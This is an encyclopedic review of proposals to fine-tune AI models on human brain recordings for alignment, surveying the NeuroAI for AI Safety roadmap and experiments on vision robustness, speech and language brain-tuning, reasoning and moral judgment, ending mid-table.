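# Fine-Tuning AI on Human Brain Data as an Alignment Proposal

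## What is being proposed, and why might brain recordings help?

To fine-tune an artificial intelligence (AI) model is to train it further, after its initial training, on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers usually use text that people have written, or people's choices between two answers. The proposal is to fine-tune on brain data as well, meaning measurements of neural activity from people who are looking, listening, reading or deciding. Supporters hope that the resulting models will perceive, reason and judge more as people do, and therefore cope better with unfamiliar situations and stay closer to human values. The proposal is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

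The fullest treatment is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of about 100 pages that Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli, Joanne Peng and colleagues published in November 2024 and revised in April 2025. The Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience and longevity research, released it. The roadmap takes its safety goals of robustness, specification and assurance from a 2018 framework by DeepMind researchers. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits when its inputs are strange or someone has tampered with them. Specification means that its objective matches what its designers actually want, and assurance means that people can understand and control it while it runs.

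Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight ways in which neuroscience might serve these goals. Fine-tuning on brain data is one. The others are models of the senses, simulations of brain and body, more detailed biophysical simulations, better cognitive architectures, an "evolutionary curriculum", inferring the brain's own reward functions, and borrowing neuroscience methods to interpret AI models. (The summary that the team posted in December 2024 lists seven, without the evolutionary curriculum.)

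The idea predates the roadmap. In 2018 the essayist Gwern Branwen, crediting a Reddit commenter called starspawn0, described in *WBE and DRL* a middle way between training a network from scratch and scanning a whole brain into a computer. Brain recordings would serve as "side data" that steers ordinary training towards how an average brain works, without copying any particular brain. Branwen was already thinking of things that are hard to label, such as moral judgments and feelings of fairness. He also suspected that a simpler method with far more ordinary data would do better on most tasks, which is still the main practical worry.

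A later forum post, *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, draws on conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and gives two reasons for recording. First, half an hour of answering questions yields more data if a device also records the person's brain activity. Second, a model that has to match human thinking as well as human sentences might be less likely to learn inhuman concepts. In January 2023, sixteen specialists spent two hours sorting such ideas into six clusters, including extracting human knowledge from brain signals and turning those signals into a reward. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, by Lisa Thiergart and Sumner Norman, the participants expected the most useful technologies to be the least feasible and the slowest to arrive. The Foresight Institute now invites grant proposals for fine-tuning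 models to match brain activations.

### The argument from shortcuts

An image classifier trained on many photos of cows on grass and camels on sand can score well by detecting only the grass or sand. It will then call a cow on a beach a camel. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and Mineault and colleagues see the same danger in training AI to imitate human behaviour. Many internal processes can produce the same answers on the training examples, so a model may learn one that no person uses. The difference shows only on unfamiliar inputs, possibly with very bad results.

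A brain recording supplements the label "cow" with some information about how the person's visual system grouped this image with others. A model that has to fit both the label and the recording has fewer shortcuts available. Mineault and colleagues compare this with process supervision, in which developers train a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as on the answer. Process supervision has helped language models with mathematics, but good step-by-step data is tedious and expensive to collect. Their proposal, brain-informed process supervision, would use brain data as evidence of the steps.

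This argument has a gap, because a recording is also a set of measurements on a limited set of inputs, and a network can learn to predict those by a shortcut too. If every cow that the participants saw stood on grass, then the grass predicts the brain's "cow" pattern as well as the animal does. Recordings help only where they rule out shortcuts that the labels allow, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

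Mineault and colleagues expect the largest benefit in four kinds of cases. The first is judgment that people find hard to label, such as moral judgment, complex emotion or long-term decisions. The word "wrong" captures only part of someone's judgment of an action, and the hope is that brain data captures more. But as the forum post on brain-computer interfaces points out, someone would first have to train a decoder that links raw signals to sentiments, and it is an open question whether the result would be better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10.

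The next case is skills that people have but cannot explain. Drivers avoid accidents without being able to say how, and people read faces or sense that a conversation has turned in the same way. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people's reports on their own mental processes are often unreliable, so pressing them for a better explanation will not necessarily help. This looks like the best of the four cases, because people's performance shows that they have the skill and lack only an explanation of it.

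In the third case, such as multi-step planning, the target is the decision process itself. The argument from shortcuts applies most directly here, but the recording must be fast and detailed enough to separate one step from the next.

The last case concerns hidden states that may not match behaviour, such as intent, malice, duplicity and sycophancy. A flatterer and an honest admirer can write the same sentence. If their brain activity differs, researchers could in principle use recordings to label the sentence as flattery or sincere praise, which they could not do from the text alone. The decoder problem is worst here because training a detector for malice requires examples that researchers already know, from some other source, to involve malice.

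### What the recordings contain

How much of this a recording can capture depends on the method. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It covers the whole brain at a resolution of about a millimetre in space and a second in time, and each measurement pools a very large number of neurons. The blood response lags the activity by several seconds, so thoughts in quick succession blur together. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals at the scalp with millisecond timing, but the skull and other tissue spread the signals out, making it hard to tell where in the brain they came from.

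Implanted electrodes give cleaner signals but require surgery. Those that penetrate the tissue can pick up single neurons, while a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface resolves a few millimetres at best. Because of the surgery, researchers get single-neuron data mostly from animals and from patients who need an implant for medical reasons. All of these signals are noisy, so the experiments tend to use many hours of recording from a few individuals.

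### How the training works

The basic recipe is much the same whatever the recording method:

1. Researchers show a set of stimuli (pictures, say, or stories) to a person and record the brain's response to each.
2. They give the same stimuli to the model and read out the activity of one or more of its internal layers. This activity is the model's representation of the stimulus.
3. They compute two errors. L_task measures how badly the model does its ordinary job, such as naming the picture. L_brain measures how badly its representations match the recordings.
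4. They adjust the model's weights a little to reduce the sum, and repeat.

The quantity to minimise is

L = L_task + λ L_brain

where λ (lambda) sets how much a better match is worth in lost task performance. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. Once training ends, the model runs without any brain attached, and the hope is that it carries the acquired structure over to new inputs. Mineault and colleagues call the general approach neural data augmentation; in work on language and speech, the usual name is brain-tuning.

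L_brain comes in two common forms. The first asks how well a linear formula can predict the brain from the model. Put the recordings in a table X, with one row per stimulus and one column per recording site, and the model's activity in a table Y with the same rows. Find the weights B that bring YB as close as possible to X, usually with a penalty on large weights. The loss is the share of the recorded variation that the prediction misses:

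L_brain = ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Researchers call success at this kind of prediction brain alignment, or a brain score. The term is unrelated to alignment with human values, and a model with a high brain score could still have harmful goals.

The second form compares similarities instead of matching recording sites to model units. It tests whether stimuli that produce similar responses in the brain also produce similar responses in the model. Suppose three photographs have the following similarities, using invented numbers on a scale where 1 means identical.

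| Pair of photographs | Brain | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, cow on sand | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Cow on grass, camel on sand | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cow on sand, camel on sand | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The untuned model groups by background, so it puts the cow on sand next to the camel. Its gaps from the brain are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. L_brain is the average of their squares, (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.217. After some tuning, the gaps shrink to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and L_brain falls to 0.03.

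Suppose the change slightly reduces accuracy, so that L_task rises from 0.10 to 0.12. With λ = 1, the total drops from 0.317 to 0.15, so training favours the change. With λ = 0.1, the total rises slightly, from 0.122 to 0.123, so training favours keeping the shortcut. The choice of λ can therefore determine whether training removes the shortcut, and there is no theory for choosing the right value.

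Mineault and colleagues sketch three schemes for using brain data in this way. In the first, a vision or language model learns to match sensory or language representations, as above. The second is for reasoning. Some language models write hidden working before they answer. In this scheme, the model would first generate hidden "brain tokens", which represent the brain activity of a person working on the problem, and then use them to produce its text. The third applies to programs that search through possible moves, as in Go. Training would lead the program to visit options about as often as a person appears to consider them, judging by neural activity.

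Only the first approach has been tested much. Several groups have used it to make image classifiers more robust, and others have improved speech models with fMRI data. Austin Meek and colleagues tried fMRI data on moral reasoning and describe the attempt as inconclusive in *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*. Work on language continues, including *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), which deals with the consequences of brain misalignment. The roadmap cites no trials of brain tokens or brain-guided search, and its authors knew of no attempt to fine-tune a model on recordings of people playing games.

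### Are human brains safe to copy?

People wage war, hold prejudices and fall for fraudsters, and a model that works more like a human brain might pick up these flaws along with the strengths. Mineault and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves, and they doubt that copying an exemplary person (their example is Gandhi) would solve the problem. They propose copying only particular properties, such as robust perception, the capacity to cooperate and the ability to work out what others think, and leaving the known flaws behind. They add that brain simulations need only be safer than the alternative routes to advanced AI.

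The aim is sensible, but L_brain does not implement it, because the loss rewards a match with whatever the recording contains, whether good or bad.

In practice it does favour some contents over others, for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random numbers and adjusted them to resemble electrode recordings from monkeys. The numbers first came to match the pattern that accounted for the most variation in the recordings. Weaker patterns came later, and under some popular measures much later. In one dataset, where the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion, the artificial data could score close to the maximum of 1 on two of the measures and still hold less information than the real neurons about which of the two an animal was attending to. These numbers did not come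 from a model, and in a real model L_task would supply some of the missing information. Still, a subtle and valuable property could easily be one of the weak patterns.

Much of the variation in neural activity is unrelated to the stimulus. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) cites an estimate that half the variance in visual-cortex activity is unrelated to encoding what the animal sees. Researchers can filter out much of this by showing each stimulus several times and keeping the part of the response that repeats, but this also keeps responses that reflect prejudice, since they repeat as well.

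Reggev, Brodie and colleagues (2020), in *Human Face-Selective Cortex Does Not Distinguish between Members of a Racial Outgroup*, scanned 29 White participants as they looked at pairs of faces. The brain normally responds less to a face it has just seen. In the fusiform face area, a region sensitive to facial identity, the response recovered when the pair showed two different White men but stayed low when it showed two different Black men, as if the same man had appeared twice. This result is for male faces; the findings for women were harder to interpret. A model tuned to match this region's responses would presumably learn to confuse Black men with one another.

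In the same experiment, the occipital face area, another face-selective region, showed no effect of race, so a designer could match that region instead. But Reggev and colleagues had picked it as a comparison because it is thought to be insensitive to identity, and a designer would presumably want face recordings for telling people apart.

Researchers can also do some selecting through experimental design. Barnett, Brooks and Freeman (2020), in *Stereotypes bias face perception via orbitofrontal–fusiform cortical interaction*, built similarity matrices much like the one above from the fMRI responses of 34 people to angry and happy, male and female faces. The matrices reflected each viewer's own tendency to see men as angry and women as happy. When a face appeared for 33 milliseconds and was then covered by a noise pattern, this bias disappeared from the matrix, although the region still responded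 differently to each kind of face. Barnett and colleagues attribute the bias partly to feedback from the frontal cortex, which the masking disrupts.

A designer could also use only the earliest part of each brain response, before stereotype patterns appear. *The neural representation of stereotype content* reports the first reproducible patterns for stereotypes at around 200 milliseconds. This restriction might be acceptable for object recognition, but it would be useless for moral judgment, because nobody can weigh a dilemma in a fifth of a second, or weigh one they never consciously saw. Averaging over many people is less drastic, but it removes only individual quirks and keeps the biases people share.

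Ordinary training data, such as text and human ratings, is also full of prejudice, but a person can read a text and discard it. Researchers can't tell what a pattern of blood oxygen encodes just by looking at it. They could discard the recordings of participants who judged badly, but they would then be selecting recordings by evaluating behaviour. The selective reply is therefore much stronger for vision, where researchers know roughly which regions to record and what the right answers are, than for cooperation or moral judgment, where they know neither with any confidence.

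## Does training on neural recordings make vision models more robust?

Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where robustness is fairly easy to measure. The hardest test is the adversarial example, an image that someone has altered slightly on purpose to cause an error. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change τ that does the most damage within a size limit ε:

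maximise loss(f(x + τ), y), subject to ‖τ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier. The most common limit, called L∞, allows no pixel to change by more than ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a change of at most 0.015 per pixel, invisible to a person, makes a classifier label a llama as a Komodo lizard with 99.63% confidence.

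The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such images throughout training and teach the model to label them correctly. Liu writes in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Through Pretraining on Neural Data*, a Stanford course project, that this often takes 3 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Training on brain data might be another defence. Changes this small don't fool people, so a model that represents images more as a brain does might resist them too, even without adversarial training.

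### Recordings from mice and monkeys

The best-known early experiments used animals. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs and recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. They trained a classifier to match the similarities among the mice's responses. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded from V1 in two macaques and trained one network both to classify images and to predict the neurons' responses. Dapello and colleagues (2022) used recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the pathway for recognising objects. The figures for that experiment are from Mineault and colleagues' roadmap.

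| Study | Recordings | Network | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 8,000 mouse V1 neurons per scan | ResNet-18 | Heavy random noise | About 50% accuracy, against 20% without brain data |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458 macaque V1 neurons | VGG-19 | 14 common distortions, such as blur | Better on 9 of the 14 |
| Dapello and colleagues | 188 macaque inferior temporal neurons | CORnet-S | Attack with ε = 0.001 | Accuracy up 20.9% |

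These tests are milder than they may look. An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The usual benchmark for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, allows about 16 times as much. Safarani and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks at all, and their network did no better than the baseline on simulated weather. The roadmap credits it with a gain of 9.0%. Since the score in the original paper is a ratio of accuracies, this is probably 9% of the baseline's accuracy and not nine percentage points. (The roadmap's largest figure, 37.1%, belongs to a network with a fixed front end modelled on macaque V1, which is a different method from training on a brain-matching loss.)

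Li and colleagues tested attacks by searching for the smallest change to an image that would fool each network. The median across images rose from 0.0025 without brain data to 0.0034 with it. For an adversarially trained network it was 0.029, more than eight times the figure with brain data. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training prepares a network for changes measured in one way, and that the network does much worse when they are measured in other ways. Their own network improved under several measures, though never by a large amount.

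### Recordings from people

Making models more robust with mouse data falls short of the roadmap's aim of making them perceive as people do, but two groups have since used human data. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used EEG from ten people who had looked at thousands of photographs of everyday objects. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers both to name the object and to predict the signal at 17 electrodes over the visual areas. The gains were small but recurred across network designs and random starting points.

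The networks that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust, as supporters of the proposal would expect, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. But the networks also differed in which layers they used to predict the EEG, and those that combined two late blocks of layers generally did better on both measures. Part of the correlation may therefore come from this difference in design.

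Shao, Ma and colleagues used high-resolution fMRI scans from the public Natural Scenes Dataset to train seven ResNet-18 networks, each matched to a different visual area, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO). All seven resisted attacks better than an undefended network. Networks matched to later areas were generally more robust than those matched to earlier ones, and the TO network was the most robust. The order held under five kinds of attack and when the networks supplied the features for writing captions. The main results come from one participant, but three others showed a similar pattern.

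This is the best evidence so far that the content of human recordings matters, because the seven networks differed only in the brain area they had to match. However, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that TO also had the cleanest signal, so its lead may partly reflect better data. TO is also known mainly for its sensitivity to motion, so it is slightly odd that it did best on still photographs. The published curves show accuracy under attack as a share of each network's accuracy on normal images, so they would hide any loss of ordinary accuracy.

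### What the controls rule out

Almost any extra training objective might make a network a little more robust. To check for this, researchers repeat the training with shuffled recordings, pairing each image with the brain's response to a different one. This keeps the overall statistics of the recordings but breaks their connection to the images. If the real recordings improve robustness more than the shuffled ones, the difference must come from information about particular images.

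Results from controls with shuffled data are mixed. Safarani and colleagues got no benefit from shuffled data. Neither did Shao and colleagues, who also tried matching a network with random weights to rule out that just adding a second output helps. But Guo and colleagues saw some gain from shuffled EEG and even from random numbers, although real EEG gave the most. In the mouse experiment, shuffled similarities raised the median change needed to fool the network from 0.0025 to 0.003, which is more than half of the improvement from the real data. Much of the earliest result on attacks therefore had little to do with how mice see.

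Even a clear win over shuffled data doesn't show that anyone needs a brain. Shuffling also destroys information that the images themselves contain, and a cheaper method might get at it directly. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found one. They noticed that the V1 similarities that Li and colleagues had used correlate at 0.83 with similarities computed from the raw pixels. They then replaced the neural targets with a crude rule:

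- If the pixel similarity of two images is above 0.8, the target is 1.
- If it is below −0.8, the target is −1.
- Otherwise the target is 0.

In effect, the network learns to treat near-duplicates as the same and most other pairs as unrelated. This training worked as well as training on the mouse data against random noise, attacks built on another network, and an attack that searches for the classifier's decision boundary. As few as 100 images gave a meaningful gain. Neither method helped against another attack, SimBA.

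I don't think this result disposes of the whole line of work, though it comes close for the mouse experiment.

Attias and colleagues tested only attackers who can query a network but can't see its weights, so the two methods might still differ under stronger attacks. Pixel similarity should also work best as a substitute for recordings from V1, because V1 neurons respond to simple features such as oriented edges. Late areas group images more by what they show, so pixel similarity should be a much poorer substitute there. The objection therefore has less force against the results from the inferior temporal cortex and TO.

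Brain data might instead have improved robustness just by pushing networks towards coarse structure, since adversarial changes often exploit fine texture. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on the fMRI-trained networks in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. The more robust networks did rely more on coarse structure. The group then trained new networks to prefer coarse structure by scrambling the finer detail in 30% or 50% of the training images. This training shifted the preference much further than brain data had, but improved robustness only modestly.

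The same experiment shows that a strong correlation with robustness may not be causal. Across the brain-trained networks, reliance on the band of medium detail that people need to recognise objects correlated almost perfectly with robustness (0.98), but training networks to rely on that band made them less robust.

Shao and colleagues now suspect that the benefit comes from how the brain arranges categories relative to one another. In their earlier work, copying only the coarse features of this arrangement reproduced the benefit, at least qualitatively. If they are right, developers might not need many more recordings, and might get the arrangement from people's judgments of which images are alike. Using such judgments also improved robustness in a study covered by The Decoder's *Human-aligned AI models prove more robust and reliable*.

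### A robust network in place of the brain

Everyone in these experiments saw normal images, so it is unclear why their recordings would make models more robust to altered ones. Mineault and colleagues studied this with a simulation in which an adversarially trained network, the teacher, stands in for the brain. Unlike a brain, the teacher can supply unlimited, noise-free activity.

They used MNIST-1D, a computer-generated dataset small enough for training many networks quickly. One student network learned only from the teacher's labels. Another also had to match the similarity patterns in the teacher's three hidden layers, on normal examples only. With the smallest training set, accuracy under attack was as follows:

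| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and matching the teacher's representations | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

So robustness can pass from one network to another through normal examples, because the student has to copy some of the teacher's strategy along with its answers. Safarani and colleagues found much the same with a teacher trained on distorted images. Their student did nearly as well as the teacher on most distortions without training on any distorted images.

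But adversarial training did even better, and adding representation matching to it gained at most about one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that developers could get the same gain by roughly doubling the computation they use for adversarial training.

One point may be too low an estimate for real brain data. The teacher's robustness came from adversarial training, so copying it may largely duplicate what adversarial training already provides. Brain data might add something that adversarial training misses, because brains seem to differ from adversarially trained networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine such networks with the macaque visual cortex and found them no more similar to it than ordinary networks.

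However, the benefit shrank and finally disappeared when Mineault and colleagues repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and added noise to the teacher's activity. Real recordings are very noisy. In the mouse data, similarities computed from single presentations correlated at only 0.39 with averages over repeated presentations, and training on the raw responses did not give the same benefit.

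Li and colleagues got around this by training a network to predict the neurons' responses and then using its predictions as targets, which raised the correlation to 0.73. Safarani and colleagues and the fMRI group did the same. The roadmap calls such predictors digital twins and describes removing noise as one of their main uses. The drawback is that the classifier learns from another network's estimate of the brain, so anything the predictor misses is lost. And because the predictor was trained only on normal images, it isn't guaranteed to be robust.

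Mineault and colleagues also criticise most of the studies for comparing brain-trained networks with undefended ones, when the useful comparison for safety is with the best defences. According to Liu, the leading models on the public RobustBench leaderboard in June 2025 correctly classified over 70% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with ε at 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker could fool the mouse-trained network on half of its images with an ε about one-ninth as large.

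### Recording responses to adversarial images

The roadmap calls the direct path from neural data to robust networks "rather narrow". It reports no known theory that explains why the method works or whether it could ever compete with the best defences. It is more optimistic that studying how the brain forms robust representations will inspire new algorithms, which would not need brain data for training.

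They also propose to fill the most obvious gap in the data by recording the brain's responses to adversarial images. Researchers would alter an image, measure the response, use that response to choose the next alteration, and then train digital twins on the results.

How much this would add depends on what the recordings contain. Li and colleagues thought it likely that an adversarial image and its original produce nearly the same response. If so, the recordings would mostly show that the two images look alike, which adversarial training already learns from the label. They would add more if the responses differed in some systematic way that labels don't capture.

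*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a method for measuring how sensitive individual sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex are to small, deliberately chosen changes in an image. If its title is right, training on recordings of single neurons would add little robustness beyond what adversarial training already provides. People's resistance to these images would then have to come from the way the brain combines many neurons, or from later processing, and researchers would need to record those processes instead.

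## What have brain recordings done for language models, reasoning and moral judgment?

The roadmap's larger hopes concern meaning, reasoning and values, and most of the evidence on these comes from language models. An early paper, *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019), fine-tuned BERT, a small text model, on recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. The tuned model predicted fMRI activity better than the original, especially in the brain's language areas. This result doesn't show whether brain-tuning makes the model better at anything else.

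### Speech models

The roadmap's main positive result for language came five years later, in Moussa, Klakow and Toneva's *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024). The paper addresses a known weakness of speech models, which can predict activity in brain regions that process meaning but do so mostly by tracking the sound of the words. The researchers brain-tuned three speech models (Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder half of Whisper), each with about 90 million parameters, on public fMRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of spoken stories.

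The model receives 16 seconds of audio. An added linear layer uses the average of the model's outputs to make a prediction for 30,000 to 50,000 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. The loss has no L_task term to preserve the model's existing abilities. Each participant gets a separate model.

Brain alignment in the language regions rose by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT on a story kept out of training, but not significantly for Whisper. In all three models, alignment depended less on low-level features of the sound after tuning. The tuned models also did better on five of six tasks, including recognising speech and linking a spoken request to the right action, such as setting an alarm. Emotion recognition barely changed.

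Moussa and colleagues ran more controls than most of the vision studies did:

- Training on scans paired with the wrong stretches of audio did not help, and often hurt.
- Further training on the story audio alone left performance about where it was.
- Copying the internal activity of a larger speech model generally helped less than the scans did.
- Copying the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, did slightly better than the scans on the two tasks where the scans had helped most. (The group tried this only with Wav2vec2.0.)

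Moussa and colleagues take the Llama 2 control as a sign that the scans taught the speech models something about meaning, since a text model captures a lot of it. But the control also suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit without a scanner. The two tasks are also odd tests of meaning. One is to detect which speech sounds occur in a clip. The other is to tell apart three sets of sentences, which linguists designed to bring out dialects, to cover the sounds of English compactly, or to add variety.

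Gains also shrank as the models grew while the amount of brain data stayed fixed. For most tasks, the group trained a simple classifier on each layer and averaged the scores. The higher scores show that the information had become easier to read out of the model, but a finished product might not improve as much.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned one model on brain scans from three people at once, using about 16 hours of listening from each. They projected the scans onto a common brain surface so that the model could use a single output layer for all three people. For a new listener, the tuned model needed only about a fifth of that person's scans to match the original model's best brain alignment. With all the scans, its alignment was up to 50% higher than the original model's.

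This saving applies to fitting an existing model to a new brain. Brain-tuning still benefited from every extra hour of data. Moussa and Toneva tested the same odd pair of tasks, and the gains grew with more scans until they matched, but did not exceed, those from copying Llama 2.

The benefits may carry across languages. In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned text models on brain scans of bilingual people reading stories in English and Chinese. The tuned models beat the originals on most language tasks, including in several languages that the participants did not speak fluently.

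### Training models to match the brain badly

If brain alignment matters for language ability, removing it should make a model worse at language. Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They used brain scans of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or transcribed radio stories.

Merlin and Toneva attached an extra output layer to predict the scans, and reversed its training signal before it reached the rest of the model. Training therefore improves the layer's predictions while pushing the rest of the model to discard the information that those predictions depend on. A second objective preserves the model's ability to predict words. For the control, they repeated the procedure with the scans in scrambled order, which leaves the model's brain alignment largely intact. They compared a misaligned model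 with its control only if both predicted words about equally well and the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse.

Across more than 200 language datasets, the misaligned models did worse than their controls significantly more often than they did better. They also did worse in all five areas tested (syntax, semantics, discourse, reasoning and morphology), although none of these differences was significant on its own when averaged over models. For GPT-2, however, the overall difference on the Harry Potter scans just missed significance (p = 0.055). Its results on the radio stories were inconsistent, which Merlin and Toneva attribute to the training having removed less of the brain alignment.

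They conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but this seems too strong. The brain's response to a sentence reflects the meanings of its words and probably some of its grammar. To defeat the extra layer, a model has to hide that information, which it also needs to do well on tests of meaning and grammar. Training a model to hide parts of speech would presumably hurt its scores as well, even without any brain data. The scrambled scans don't control for this because they contain no usable information about the text for the model to hide. The experiment does establish that information useful for predicting brain responses overlaps with information useful for language.

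Merlin and Toneva also ran the experiment in the other direction. Models tuned towards the real scans beat controls tuned towards scrambled scans in every setting. They also beat the original models, which had no extra training, in most settings, but lost to them in some.

### What a brain score measures

A model can also get a high brain score for reasons that have little to do with language. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data behind an influential claim that GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, could account for all the explainable brain activity in one fMRI dataset. Participants had read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence.

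Earlier studies had split these sentences at random into training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage often landed in both. Because fMRI is slow, scans taken seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor with no linguistic content, which encoded only which passage a scan came from and which scans were close to it in time. It predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did, and it accounted for about 82% of what GPT2-XL had explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

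Keeping whole passages together removes this leak. Most of GPT2-XL's remaining score came from sentence length, the sentence's position in the passage, and word representations that ignore context. Sentence length and position alone explained the entire score of an untrained GPT2-XL.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) adds the more general problem that researchers comparing language models with the brain have no good way to tell a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation. In vision, they know roughly the order of the brain's processing stages and can compare a model's layers with them, but they have no such standard for language.

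The brain-tuning results hold up fairly well against this criticism. Moussa and colleagues tested on a whole story that the model had not trained on, Merlin and Toneva held out whole sections of text, and gains on language tasks don't depend on brain scores. But if sentence length alone can raise a brain score, a higher score is weak evidence that a model has come to think more like people.

### Deductive reasoning

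The most ambitious positive result so far is about reasoning. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used public fMRI scans of ten people solving 70 logic problems with made-up words. One problem was whether "Ken is pink" follows from "all blons are pink" and "Ken is a blon." The people answered 86.4% of the problems correctly on average. Ten language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, scored between 71.4% and 97.1%.

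Brain scores were again easy to misread. The models accounted for about 76% of the explainable activity in reasoning regions across all the problems, but only about 27% within either of the two problem types, because much of the higher figure came from distinguishing the two types.

Xiao and colleagues then used the scans to correct the models' mistakes while they ran:

1. For each participant and each of the model's middle layers, fit a linear map W that predicts the participant's scan v from the layer's activity r.
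2. Take a problem that the model got wrong and the participant got right. Measure the similarity between Wr and v.
3. Find the small change in r that would increase this similarity fastest. In symbols, the steering direction is ∇ᵣ Sim(Wr, v).
4. Move r that way in small steps, up to a set distance, and check the model's answer after every five steps. Stop when the answer is correct.

With this method, Xiao and colleagues report correcting 100% of the errors of six models. The formula for the direction doesn't contain the correct answer, but the rest of the procedure uses that answer to select the problems and participants and to decide when to stop. An error also counts as corrected if the method works with the scans of any one of the ten participants. Because the only possible answers are "True" and "False", any push that changes a wrong answer makes it right.

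The 100% means that, for every error, at least one person's scan flipped the answer somewhere within the permitted distance. Choosing the right scan and distance for a new problem would require already knowing its answer. Individual participants' scans succeeded on 52% to 86% of the errors they were tried on. When the group steered answers that were already correct, between 1.6% and 37.6% became wrong, depending on how far they allowed the activity to move. Correct answers flipped less often than wrong ones, which is mildly encouraging, but a model is probably less certain of its wrong answers and so easier to steer away from them.

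The random-signal baseline is more informative. Xiao and colleagues replaced the scans with random numbers and kept everything else the same, including the stopping rule. When only small changes were allowed, the random numbers corrected far fewer errors than the scans did, so the scans do contain something useful.

It is unclear what that is. It could partly be the answer itself, since participants responded by pressing one of two buttons and the selected regions include the precentral gyrus, which contains motor cortex. A fine-tuning experiment provides evidence against this explanation, because simple codes for the correct answers, used in place of the scans, helped no more than random numbers did. The group does not report the same control for steering.

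On new problems, which are a fairer test, the average of the successful directions improved accuracy for four of the six models and had no effect on the other two.

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned all ten models, either on the correct answers alone or on the answers plus a term that rewards similarity to the scans. Adding the scans raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with a range of 0.5 to 6.4. The gain of up to 13 points cited in the paper's abstract comes from one model, Mistral-7B, on a type of logic problem absent from the training data. It is the difference between the best of five runs with scans (83.7%) and the best of five without (70.5%). Replacing the scans with random numbers also raised accuracy compared with training on answers alone, though by significantly less, so part of the 2.2-point gain is not due to the brain data.

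The gain persisted when the group gave Mistral-7B up to 192 extra computer-generated problems with answers. A second dataset, in which people compared pairs of images, gave similar results, although steering corrected only about 80% of errors there.

These results give only limited support to the roadmap's idea of brain-informed process supervision, because each problem contributed one overall fMRI response per person, not a record of the separate steps. The models tuned towards successfully steered activity became more accurate but not clearly more brain-like, as their standard brain scores did not consistently rise. Xiao and colleagues point out that people make mistakes too, so a more accurate model need not resemble them more. That is reasonable, but it means the improvement can't count as evidence that greater similarity to people makes models better. The group also chose models that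 still make mistakes on simple problems, which leaves open whether scans could help the strongest ones.

### Moral and social judgment

The attempt at moral reasoning mentioned earlier is the closest of these experiments to human values. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used scans of people who read short scenarios and rated how wrong each action was. They fine-tuned four models of the BERT family on these scans and on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a benchmark that tests whether a model agrees with ordinary moral judgments. Average accuracy on the main test set was as follows:

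| Model | Tuned on ETHICS only | Tuned on ETHICS and scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% (7 runs) | 57.0% (35 runs) |
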